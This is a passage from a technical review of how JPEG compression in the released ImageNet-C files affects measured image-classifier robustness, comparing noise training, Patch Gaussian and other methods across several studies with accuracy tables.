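The halving comes entirely from shot noise and impulse noise. On the nine matched types that are not noise, the benefit grew slightly, from 3.0 points in memory to 3.9 from the files. This is because noise training clearly hurts performance on fog and contrast in memory but barely does so in the files.

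### Fog and contrast at each severity

This table shows the fog and contrast scores by severity. The last two columns give the effect of noise training, measured as the noise-trained model's accuracy minus the plain model's.

| Corruption and severity | Plain, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Plain, files | Noise-trained, files | Effect of noise training, in memory | Effect of noise training, files |
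|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| Contrast 2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 55.6 | 57.3 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| Contrast 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 | −6.3 | +0.4 |
| Contrast 4 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 | −13.4 | −3.1 |
| Contrast 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 | −6.9 | −1.3 |
| Fog 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| Fog 2 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 | 57.7 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
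| Fog 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | −5.8 | +0.1 |
| Fog 4 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 | −6.8 | −0.7 |
| Fog 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 | −11.4 | −2.5 |

In memory, noise training reduced accuracy in all ten rows, by as much as 13.4 points at contrast 4. From the files, the loss at contrast 4 was 3.1 points, and at the two mildest severities of both corruptions noise training seemed to help. (At fog 3 the two models are effectively tied, since 0.1 points is 52 images.)

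The plain model did worse on the JPEG files, and the noise-trained model improved only at fog 5, by less than a point. At contrast 4, the plain model lost 14.5 points and the noise-trained model lost 4.2. Part of this difference is a floor effect, because the noise-trained model started at 17% accuracy and had less to lose than the plain model, which started at 31%. But the plain model also lost a larger share of its correct answers, 47% against 24%. At contrast 1 to 3, where neither model is near the floor, the share it lost was again about twice as large. This would be expected if the plain model relies more on faint detail that compression removes.

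CIFAR-10-C stores its images as raw arrays, so the effect can be checked without JPEG compression. On this dataset, training a network on noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 reduced its accuracy on the contrast corruption from 92.2% to 58.9%, and on fog from 90.4% to 71.5%. Noise training therefore harms performance on these corruptions in a second dataset too, and the near-zero averages from the ImageNet-C files are misleading.

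### Whether compression explains the whole gap

Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to JPEG, with varying confidence. Beside the space shuttle picture, they say the drop is "due entirely to subtle compression artifacts", but in the appendix they write only that this appears to be the cause. Their direct evidence is a picture of white noise before and after compression. They do not report the obvious control of saving their in-memory images as JPEGs and testing the models again.

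Without that control, the two sets of images being compared may differ in several ways. Ford and colleagues do not state the image size, the crop or the random seed for either test.

Different random seeds can't explain the gaps between the in-memory and JPEG scores. Drawing fresh noise for 50,000 images would change a score by at most a few tenths of a point, and the gaps are many times larger.

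A general difference in preparation, such as cropping, is also unlikely to explain much of the loss. Test programs commonly crop each photograph to its centre. The released files are already cropped, so cropping them again would remove part of the object, which should lower accuracy on every corruption type. But accuracy fell by only 2.6 and 1.7 points on brightness, hardly changed on zoom blur, and rose slightly for both models on elastic. The cause of the large losses therefore affected some corruptions much more than others.

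The fog and contrast scores are good evidence that compression does this. By the earlier calculation, which assumed that the files have quality 85, saving a picture at contrast 1 or fog 1 does about as much damage as saving the full-contrast photograph at quality 63. The plain model lost 8.4% of its correct answers at contrast 1 and 8.8% at fog 1. Fog 5 corresponds to quality 42, which is between contrast 2 (quality 50) and contrast 3 (quality 33). The model lost 16% at fog 5, which is also between its losses at contrast 2 (12%) and contrast 3 (22%).

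The model lost less accuracy from JPEG compression on fog 5 than on contrast 3, even though fog 5 was slightly harder in memory (51.0% accuracy against 53.9%). The difficulty of the images alone therefore doesn't explain why some corruptions lost more than others.

The same reasoning helps explain the 5.7-point loss on contrast 1, which looks too large for a mild corruption and light compression. The brightness images were about as hard for the plain model in memory, but they keep most of their contrast, and the loss on them was 2.6 points. That leaves roughly 3 points that could come from rounding away faint detail, which is a more believable amount.

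The gap on the JPEG corruption is much harder to explain. A light second compression should barely change these images, yet the plain model lost 6.2 points and the noise-trained model lost 8.1. Most of the gap probably has another cause, at least on this corruption.

### Image size as another explanation

Inception v3 normally takes images of 299×299 pixels. The benchmark's README, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, describes the ImageNet-C files as standard size, and its leaderboard uses 224×224. If Ford and colleagues corrupted 299-pixel images in memory but enlarged 224-pixel files to fit the network, the two tests differed in resolution as well as compression.

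This would explain the JPEG result. A JPEG block is always 8 pixels wide, so a 299-pixel image has about 37 blocks across and a 224-pixel image has 28. Each block covers more of the object in the smaller image, so the same quality setting destroys more of the information the model uses.

A difference in image size would also explain why the blurs gave different results. The models lost between 7 and 11 points on defocus and glass blur, but on zoom blur the plain model lost 1.5 and the noise-trained one lost nothing. The benchmark's code sets defocus blur by a radius in pixels and glass blur by the distance in pixels over which it shuffles neighbouring points. A radius of 10 pixels is 3.3% of the width of a 299-pixel image but 4.5% of a 224-pixel one, so these corruptions are stronger on the smaller image. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture magnified by fixed percentages, so it is about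 equally strong at any size. Compression does not clearly explain the different results, particularly since Lieberman and colleagues found that JPEG reproduces glass-blurred images almost perfectly.

For noise, the more important change would be the enlargement itself. Suppose a program enlarges a noisy image by blending neighbouring pixels linearly. In one direction, a new pixel that lies a fraction $t$ of the way between two old ones gets noise $(1-t)n_1 + t\,n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over all positions, its variance is

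$$\sigma^2\int_0^1\big[(1-t)^2+t^2\big]\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$$

Blending in both directions leaves $\tfrac{4}{9}$, or 44%, of the noise energy. Adjacent pixels also share some of the original noise values, so enlarging an image from 224 to 299 pixels raises the average correlation between their noise from zero to about 0.47.

JPEG's colour averaging has a similar but weaker effect and, unlike enlargement, also links the three colour channels. A model that relied on noise being independent from pixel to pixel could therefore fail after either operation. The 27-to-29-point losses on noise could have come from either operation or both.

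The noise-trained model may also have been sensitive to how the noise was made. Ford and colleagues report 65.2% accuracy on noise like its training noise, with a reported standard deviation of 0.4. On the benchmark's severity-5 noise, applied in memory with a standard deviation of 0.38, the model scored 57%. They do not say whether every image in the first test had noise of strength 0.4 or a random strength up to that. If the strength was fixed, the model did 8 points worse on slightly weaker noise, and some detail such as the clipping of pixel values must be the cause.

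It is unclear whether the image sizes differed. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released Inception-sized editions of their benchmark, which Ford and colleagues may have used. Ford and colleagues cite an online folder for the JPEG files that Ecosyste.ms lists as a mirror for the standard-sized images. But they cite the same folder for CIFAR-10-C, so it held more than one dataset at the time, and an Inception-sized edition may have been among them. If they used such an edition, the size explanation fails and the losses on the JPEG corruption remain unexplained. The small rise on elastic images is unexplained either way.

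### Another noise-trained Inception v3 on the released files

Light JPEG compression does not seem to reliably undo the effect of noise training, because other noise-trained models did much better on the released files than Ford and colleagues' model. Rusak and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on Gaussian noise to compare with that model. On the JPEG files, it scored 60.8% on Gaussian noise, 59.6% on shot noise and 59.4% on impulse noise, while Ford and colleagues' model had scored 40.3%, 38.8% and 37.7%. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the benchmark's five noise strengths. It reached 67% on Gaussian noise from the files, about what Ford and colleagues' model achieved in memory.

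Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on clean photographs, while Ford and colleagues trained from scratch. Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of each batch, and for the Inception model they always used a standard deviation of 0.4, while Ford and colleagues varied the strength of the noise. Nothing in Rusak and colleagues' newer method specifically trains a model to handle compressed noise, so it is not obvious why the method should protect against JPEG.

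The plain models' scores also differ. Rusak and colleagues' plain Inception v3 had a clean accuracy of 77.2%, similar to the 75.9% of Ford and colleagues' plain model. Tested on the JPEG files, it scored 57.4% on pixelation, against 38.2% for Ford and colleagues' model, but only 42.2% on fog, against 52.4%. On the JPEG corruption it scored 56.9%, close to the 56.2% that Ford and colleagues measured in memory. Separate training runs can produce different weaknesses, but 19 points is a wide gap for two plain models of the same design. A difference in how the two groups prepared the images could also explain it.

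Rusak and colleagues followed the benchmark's advice and used only the JPEG files, noting that Ford and colleagues had found lower accuracy with them. Their scores therefore don't measure how much compression reduced their own models' accuracy, but they do show that a noise-trained Inception v3 can keep most of its accuracy on the released noisy images. The fall from 57% to 10% comes from one model and one test set-up, so it would be wrong to treat it as the usual effect of the file format.

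The overall averages in Rusak and colleagues' comparison also cover different sets of corruptions. Their own averages, 41.6% for the plain model and 49.5% for the noise-trained one, include Gaussian noise, but the 38.8% and 42.7% they reprint for comparison do not. Without Gaussian noise, their noise-trained model averages 48.7%, which reduces its lead over Ford and colleagues' model (42.7%) from 6.8 points to 6.0.

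### Later comparisons

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* has the largest later set of paired scores. It covers 204 models and separates in-memory from on-disk corruptions because of Ford and colleagues' finding. Its appendix reports that JPEG can affect accuracy significantly, citing the paper's own scores. For some models, though, the comparison is biased as a test of compression. The project trained several ResNet-50s on individual corruptions, using the same code as for its in-memory tests. A ResNet-50 trained on that code's Gaussian noise is tested on the same kind of noise in memory, but the files have both a different program's noise and compression, either of which could lower its score.

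The project released its data, so anyone could use the JPEG corruption as a control across all these models, as suggested earlier. The models date from 2020 or before.

No published study through 2026 seems to have saved the same corrupted images as both PNG and JPEG and scored a model on each. Such a study would be easy to run. If the noise, size and crop were the same in both sets, any difference in accuracy would come from JPEG. Repeating the test with 224-pixel images enlarged to 299 pixels would measure the effect of resizing, and including the JPEG corruption would show whether its 6-to-8-point loss recurs. Without such a test on current models, the size of the compression effect on them is unknown.

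## How JPEG files change the measured benefit of robustness training

Researchers mainly use ImageNet-C to compare training methods, and JPEG compression can distort those comparisons because it reduces the measured benefit of some methods much more than others. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested the same models on the released JPEG files and on a version without the extra compression. Noise training reduced errors by about 2% on the JPEG files and 10% without the extra compression. Nearly all of that difference comes from the three noise corruptions.

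### Cutout, noise training and Patch Gaussian

Lopes and colleagues compared three ways of altering the training photographs. Cutout fills a random square of each photograph with the dataset's average colour, and other researchers had found that it improves accuracy on clean images. Noise training, as in Ford and colleagues' experiment, adds Gaussian noise of random strength to the whole photograph. Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and colleagues introduced, adds the noise only inside a randomly placed square. With a very large square, it is the same as noise training, and with very strong noise, it wipes out the square's contents, much as Cutout does.

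They applied these methods to ResNet-50 and to ResNet-200, a deeper network of the same family. They chose the settings that gave the most robustness to Gaussian noise while keeping clean accuracy above a threshold (76.0% for ResNet-50). Because noise training lowers clean accuracy, this rule selected weak noise, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, whereas Ford and colleagues used 0.4. With Patch Gaussian, the standard deviation could be as high as 1.0 and the model still reached 76.0%.

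### Two scores with different baselines

Each model has two mCEs, which are on different scales, and Lopes and colleagues do not multiply either by 100. The mCE for the released files averages 15 corruption types and divides by AlexNet's errors. The mCE without the extra compression leaves out glass blur, motion blur and snow, and divides by the errors of Lopes and colleagues' own plain ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 scores 0.753 on the released files and exactly 1 without the extra compression because the scales differ, not because of JPEG.

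A simple remedy is to divide each model's mCE by the plain model's mCE on the same version of the test images. For noise training on ResNet-50, this gives 0.739/0.753, or 0.981, on the JPEG files and 0.898 without compression. The table shows the resulting percentage changes, where negative numbers mean fewer errors. Each row compares a model with the plain model of the same size, except the AutoAugment row, which compares two models trained with AutoAugment.

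| Network and training method | All types, files | All types, no extra JPEG | Without noise types, files | Without noise types, no extra JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Cutout | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.4% | +0.5% |
| ResNet-50, noise training | −1.9% | −10.2% | −1.2% | −0.9% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | −5.2% | −12.8% | −3.5% | −3.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, Patch Gaussian | −2.7% | −8.9% | −2.2% | −2.2% |
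| ResNet-200, Cutout | −0.6% | −0.8% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| ResNet-200, noise up to 0.1 | −2.5% | −9.8% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| ResNet-200, noise up to 0.2 | −4.6% | −11.0% | −3.1% | −1.0% |
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | −10.5% | −16.5% | −7.6% | −7.4% |

These ratios are approximate because the two versions cover different corruption types, and because dividing one average by another gives more weight to the types on which the plain model did badly relative to AlexNet. Even so, every method that adds noise looks much better without the extra compression, while Cutout's results barely change. Without the noise corruptions, the two versions agree to within about half a point for Patch Gaussian and about two points for noise training.

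### The change in error on each corruption type

Lopes and colleagues also give scores for single corruption types, which allow an exact comparison. Dividing a model's corruption error by the plain model's cancels AlexNet's errors:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}^{f}_c}{\mathrm{CE}^{\text{plain}}_c} = \frac{\sum_{s} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{plain}}_{s,c}}$$

The next table does this for ResNet-50 on the 12 types that both versions share.

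| Corruption type | Noise training, files | Noise training, no extra JPEG | Patch Gaussian, files | Patch Gaussian, no extra JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −4.0% | −38.0% | −11.6% | −41.5% |
| Shot noise | −5.7% | −37.5% | −12.3% | −42.3% |
| Impulse noise | −5.4% | −38.2% | −12.8% | −42.3% |
| Defocus blur | −4.2% | −5.0% | −7.9% | −7.8% |
| Zoom blur | −1.1% | −0.1% | −4.2% | −3.7% |
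| Frost | −4.0% | −8.1% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| Fog | +1.4% | +7.3% | −3.9% | −2.2% |
| Brightness | +1.7% | +1.9% | +1.7% | −1.0% |
| Contrast | +0.8% | +5.1% | −4.5% | −4.4% |
| Elastic | −4.4% | −3.3% | −2.3% | −1.8% |
| Pixelation | +0.8% | −2.6% | −7.0% | −4.3% |
| JPEG | +2.1% | −3.4% | −3.3% | −0.2% |
| Average | −1.8% | −10.2% | −5.9% | −12.8% |

On the three noise types, noise training reduced errors by 38% without the extra compression and by 5% on the JPEG files. For Ford and colleagues' Inception v3, it reduced noise errors by 46% on images kept in memory and by 6% on images read from the files. Justin Gilmer and Ekin Cubuk worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent, but the studies used different networks and very different amounts of training noise.

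The fog and contrast results also follow the same pattern as the Inception model's. Noise training raised errors by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast without the extra compression, but by only about 1% on each with the JPEG files. Patch Gaussian reduced errors on both corruptions in both versions, so the increase that is mostly missed when testing on the JPEG files seems to come from adding noise to the whole image.

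A deeper network also copes better with noise, even when it hasn't been trained on it. The plain ResNet-200 made about 12% fewer errors than the plain ResNet-50 on the noise types in the released files, and about 13% fewer without the extra compression. The released files therefore shrink the improvement that comes from training on noise, but not every improvement on noisy images.

Testing on the JPEG files makes noise training look less useful compared with using a larger network. On these files, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200 reduces mCE by about 10%, five times as much as noise training does. Without the extra compression, the larger network reduces mCE by 12%, and noise training, which needs much less computation, reduces it by 10%.

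These numbers don't measure how much accuracy a model loses to compression, because each version has its own baseline. Absolute accuracy can be calculated only for the JPEG files. Multiplying each model's relative error by AlexNet's 88.6% error on Gaussian noise, then subtracting the result from 100%, gives an accuracy of 37.5% for the plain ResNet-50, 40.0% for the noise-trained one and 44.8% for Patch Gaussian. All three are well below the 67% of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was trained on stronger noise.

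### Why training on noise might help less with the files

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) offers a general explanation for such results. It uses a network's features to measure how similar altered training images are to corrupted test images, and finds that this similarity strongly predicts the error on a corruption. Noise training makes the training images resemble images with independent noise. JPEG compression removes that independence, which could make the test images less similar to the training images. The gains from Cutout and a deeper network do not depend on that resemblance, which is consistent with their being nearly unchanged. This explanation is still a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring the similarity separately for noise before and after compression.

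The same idea might explain why Patch Gaussian keeps more of its benefit on the files. The 2021 study finds that a small fraction of similar training images can be enough, and Patch Gaussian produces a wide range of noise strengths. Stronger training noise seems to help. On ResNet-200, training with a maximum noise strength of 0.1 reduced noise errors on the files by 8.5%, and raising the maximum to 0.2 reduced them by about 11%. Patch Gaussian reduced them by 23%, but it used noise of up to 1.0 and left part of many images clean, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise's strength from the effect of its placement.

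CIFAR-10-C has no JPEG step, so Lopes and colleagues' tests on it provide a rough check. Their overall scores imply that noise training reduced a Wide ResNet's errors on the benchmark's noise corruptions by about 55%. The images are much smaller and the network is different, but a large benefit is evidently normal when the noise isn't compressed.

### Other differences between the two sets of images

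Compression may not be the only difference here either. Lopes and colleagues took their uncompressed images from a dataset distributed through TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The dataset's change log lists an initial release and a later one that added missing corruptions and fixed the "crop/resize ordering" and the file encoding. Lopes and colleagues had only 12 types of corruption, so they probably used the initial release. If so, their images may have been cropped and resized differently from the released JPEG files. The change log does not explain the encoding fault, so it is also unclear whether the initial release fully avoided compression.

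As in the Inception experiment, the results on the benchmark's own JPEG corruption suggest that something besides the extra compression differed between the tests. On that corruption, noise training reduced errors by 3.4% without the extra compression but increased them by 2.1% on the files. Both tests used the same trained models, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the change. The 5.5-point shift is small compared with the 33-point shift on noise, but that comparison is not decisive, because resizing an image after adding noise changes the noise much more than it changes JPEG blocks.

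Image size is less of a problem than it was for Inception v3, because the standard released files fit a ResNet without enlargement. However, Lopes and colleagues do not say how they prepared the files, and some test programs rescale every image. The loss of benefit was still about as large as in the Inception experiment, so the mismatch between 224 and 299 pixels is less likely to have been the main cause there.

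### Whether the order of methods changes

Lopes and colleagues also tried three standard additions to training. Label smoothing trains a model to put slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Dropblock switches off connected regions of the network's internal activity, and weight decay penalises large weights. The table lists all nine ResNet-50 models trained for 90 passes through the data, from best to worst on the released files.

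| Training method | mCE, files | mCE, no extra JPEG | Without noise types, files | Without noise types, no extra JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian + Dropblock | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.726 | 0.961 |
| Patch Gaussian | 0.714 | 0.872 | 0.736 | 0.969 |
| Patch Gaussian + label smoothing | 0.720 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.966 |
| Dropblock | 0.734 | 0.971 | 0.743 | 0.974 |
| Noise training | 0.739 | 0.898 | 0.754 | 0.991 |
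| Plain | 0.753 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| Cutout | 0.758 | 1.007 | 0.766 | 1.005 |
| Label smoothing | 0.760 | 1.01 | 0.765 | 1.01 |
| Larger weight decay | 0.766 | 1.02 | 0.777 | 1.03 |

Of the 36 pairs among the nine models, 33 rank in the same order on the files as without the extra compression. Two of the three reversals involve label smoothing. Adding label smoothing to Patch Gaussian worsens mCE from 0.714 to 0.720 on the files, but improves it from 0.872 to 0.868 without the extra compression. Patch Gaussian with label smoothing ranks third on the files and first without the extra compression.

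These differences are under 1%, and Lopes and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Their plain ResNet-50 scored 0.753 on the files, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's scored 0.767. That gap may partly reflect different training recipes, but it is more than twice the change from 0.714 to 0.720. A reversal this small is not a sound basis for choosing a training method.

The disagreement may still reflect a real effect. Label smoothing slightly improves the scores without noise types in both versions, so the disagreement must come from the noise types. Calculated from the averages, the corruption error on those types rose with label smoothing from about 0.63 to 0.66 on the JPEG files and stayed nearly the same without the extra compression. A change of 6% on three corruptions is stronger evidence than a change of under 1% on fifteen, but it still comes from one model of each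 kind.

The remaining reversal, between Dropblock and noise training, matters more. On the JPEG files the two are nearly tied, with Dropblock at 0.734 and noise training at 0.739 (lower is better). Without the extra compression, noise training is far ahead, at 0.898 against 0.971 for Dropblock. The opposite happens when models of different sizes are compared. The plain ResNet-200 clearly leads the ResNet-50 with Patch Gaussian on the files (0.675 against 0.714) but is slightly behind it without the extra compression (0.881 against 0.872).

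When the noise types are left out, leaving blur, weather and digital corruptions, only one of the 36 pairs of methods changes order between the two versions. That pair is Cutout and label smoothing, which differ by 0.001 on the JPEG files. The choice of version matters most when one method trains on noise and the other does not.

This affects comparisons with models that have only been scored on the JPEG files. Lopes and colleagues compared a version of Patch Gaussian with another group's ResNet-50, trained on both ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures. Both had an mCE of 0.693. The texture-trained model was better outside the noise types, 0.699 against 0.718, and Patch Gaussian was better on noise. Removing the compression helps Patch Gaussian most on noise, so it would probably score better than the texture-trained model on uncompressed images, but the texture-trained model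 has not been scored on them.

### A larger set of paired scores

The 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* include 13 ResNet-50s each trained on a single corruption and one trained on four. Training used the same corruption code as the in-memory tests, with a random severity for each image. Training on one corruption generally helped with that corruption and did little for the others.

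The project's overall averages cannot show how much of a training benefit remains on JPEG files, because they combine 19 tests on images in memory with 19 on JPEG files read from disk. Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 42.1% to 45.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.0%. The gain on corrupted images could be the same in both sets of tests, or it could be nearly 7 points in memory and zero on the JPEG files. Training on JPEG compression alone left the average slightly lower, at 41.8%, even though half of the tests used JPEG files. Training on compressed images therefore seems to help little in general, although this model was not trained on noise and compression together.

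The two versions differ in the order of operations as well as in their corruption code. According to the README of *imagenet testbed*, the project's public code, the program resizes and crops a photograph before applying an in-memory corruption. Its example for ResNet-50 resizes to 256 pixels and crops to 224. The released files are already corrupted, so any resizing happens after the corruption. If the program processes these files like ordinary photographs, it enlarges them from 224 to 256 pixels, which could make noise-trained models look worse on them even without JPEG compression.

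The choice of version also changed the project's result on whether a model's accuracy on corrupted images can predict its accuracy on new photographs. The project measured "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on a changed test set minus the accuracy predicted from its clean score. It then correlated effective robustness on each corruption with effective robustness on new photographs, across models trained for robustness or on extra data. The table gives some of these correlations for ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set in the style of ImageNet, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

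| Corruption type | ImageNetV2, in memory | ImageNetV2, files | ObjectNet, in memory | ObjectNet, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Defocus blur | 0.27 | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Fog | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| JPEG | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

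Robustness to corruption had a higher correlation with performance on ImageNetV2 when it was measured on the JPEG files than when it was measured in memory. This was true for all 18 corruption types available in both versions, and the average difference was 0.12. For ObjectNet, the correlation was higher with the files for 17 of the 18 types, and the average difference was 0.22. Someone who tested only in memory would conclude that robustness to defocus blur is unrelated to performance on ObjectNet, but would find a moderate relationship using the files.

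The pattern across corruptions does not support JPEG very well as the cause of the change in the correlations, even though the new photographs are files of the same general kind. Compression alters noise much more than a brightened photograph, yet the correlations for noise changed by only about 0.1, while those for brightness changed by 0.22 and 0.37. The specially trained ResNet-50s are another plausible cause. A model trained on the project's brightness code should score unusually well on the in-memory brightness test without becoming any better at new photographs, which would lower the in-memory correlations.

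Recomputing the correlations without those 14 models would test this explanation. The remaining models' scores would also show whether JPEG files change how methods rank across a much wider range of networks, though all of the original 204 models date from 2020 or earlier. The project stores every model's prediction for every test image, about a billion predictions, so a researcher could also count the photographs that each model labels correctly in one version and wrongly in the other.

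## How accuracy falls with JPEG quality, and how much retraining recovers

Saving a photograph as a high-quality JPEG barely lowers an image classifier's accuracy. The loss is about one percentage point at quality 50 and grows quickly below quality 20. Retraining a model on compressed images usually recovers more than half of the lost accuracy. These results come from photographs without added noise, fog or blur, so they help show how much of the accuracy gap between in-memory and released test images could come from damage to the photograph alone.

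### Nine classifiers from quality 90 down to 10

The widest set of measurements is in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*. Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues tested nine classifiers already trained on ImageNet on photographs saved at qualities from 10 to 90, compressing each photograph at full size before the usual shrinking and cropping. All nine designs date from 2019 or earlier. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, and "uncompressed" again means only that the photograph was not compressed a second time.

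| Classifier | Uncompressed | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 66.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 67.0 |
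| ResNeXt-101 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| VGG-19 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 59.3 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| EfficientNet B3 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| Average loss | – | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 10.7 |

At quality 90, six of the nine classifiers scored very slightly higher than on the uncompressed photographs, so any real effect is too small to see. Accuracy stays nearly flat down to about quality 70. It falls more between quality 20 and quality 10 than it does between the uncompressed photographs and quality 20.

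Part of this sudden drop comes from the quality scale itself. Lowering quality from 90 to 80 doubles the size of JPEG's rounding steps, and so does lowering it from 40 to 20. Going from 20 to 10 doubles them again, except where they reach the limit of 255. The average loss is 1.5, 4.0 and 10.7 points at qualities 40, 20 and 10, so each doubling multiplies the loss by about 2.7. Measured against step size, the loss grows steadily, with no obvious threshold.

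EfficientNet B3 lost the most accuracy at quality 80 (0.6 points) but the least at quality 10 (6.7 points), so a classifier's loss from light compression does not reliably predict its loss from heavy compression.

Light compression can still sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that depends on very fine patterns. Ehrlich and colleagues also tested two networks that detect AI-generated pictures. One classifies a picture patch by patch, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 53% at quality 90, little better than guessing. The other classifies the whole picture and still scored 99.8% at quality 90, though it fell to 54% at quality 10. The training data for both included some lightly compressed pictures. Noise-trained classifiers may also be sensitive to light compression, even though the accuracy curves of ordinary classifiers are flat.

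### Compressing before or after the picture shrinks

Accuracy loss depends heavily on whether images are compressed before or after they are shrunk. ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption (qualities 25 down to 7) lowers accuracy far more than you would expect from the table. Based on the errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, ResNet-50's average accuracy on this corruption is about 53%, 23 points below its clean score, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost only 12 points at quality 10.

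Four of the benchmark's five severities use quality 10 or higher. If each of these lowered accuracy by at most 12 points, the quality-7 images would have to lower it by at least 66 points for the average loss to reach 23. That would leave the classifier with only about 10% accuracy, which is hard to believe for such a small change in quality. The benchmark's light second compression should add little damage, so it is unlikely to be the cause of the discrepancy.

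A better explanation is that the benchmark's pictures are already only 224 pixels wide when JPEG divides them into blocks. If an average ImageNet photograph is compressed first, shrinking its shorter side to 256 pixels, a common first step in preparing images, reduces each 8-pixel block to about 5 pixels and blends some of the rounding errors together. Compressing after shrinking keeps each block at 8 pixels, so it covers about 2.6 times as much of the object's area. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed first because they considered the loss from the opposite order unrealistically large.

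The older networks in the benchmark's table varied widely in how much accuracy they lost to JPEG compression. AlexNet lost about 17 points, ResNet-18 lost 21, and VGG-11 and VGG-19 each lost about 30. VGG-11 was over 12 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs but no better on compressed ones. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, reduced VGG-19's drop in accuracy to about 25 points.

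In *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026) also compressed images after shrinking them. They cropped ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224, then compressed them without chroma subsampling. They report file size in bits per pixel instead of JPEG quality. ImageNet's original JPEGs take about 5 bits per pixel. The first two columns of scores below are for ordinary JPEG. The last is for JPEG files about the same size as those in the second column, but with rounding steps that Zheng and colleagues tuned for each classifier.

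| Classifier | JPEG, 10.1 bits per pixel | JPEG, about 2 bits per pixel | Loss | Tuned steps, about 2 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 69.5% | 2.3 | 70.4% |
| MnasNet | 73.4% | 71.2% | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 82.1% | 78.2% | 4.0 | 79.5% |
| Swin-T | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.5 | 77.8% |

The two newer and more accurate designs, ConvNeXt-tiny and Swin-T, lost the most accuracy. Swin-T lost more than twice as much as MobileNetV2 at almost the same file size. Newer classifiers therefore do not necessarily handle compression better, although these four designs date only from 2018 to 2022.

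How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, a MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 40.9% when ordinary JPEG shrank the files from 8.7 to 0.25 bits per pixel. Telling similar birds apart presumably requires more of the detail that JPEG discards.

Ehrlich and colleagues found that light compression lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point. The loss from compressing the photograph itself is probably larger for ImageNet-C, because its files are smaller. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest a loss of a few points at most, unless the files are smaller than 2 bits per pixel. Both estimates are far below the 27 points that Ford and colleagues' noise-trained model lost on Gaussian noise. If compression caused that 27-point loss, it must have done so mainly by changing the noise.

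### Two reports that compression does little harm

An early study found classifiers much less sensitive to JPEG. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam tested four networks, including a version of AlexNet and VGG-16, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Preliminary tests showed no significant loss of accuracy between qualities 100 and 20, so they focused on qualities 2 to 20. They concluded that accuracy begins to fall only below about quality 10.

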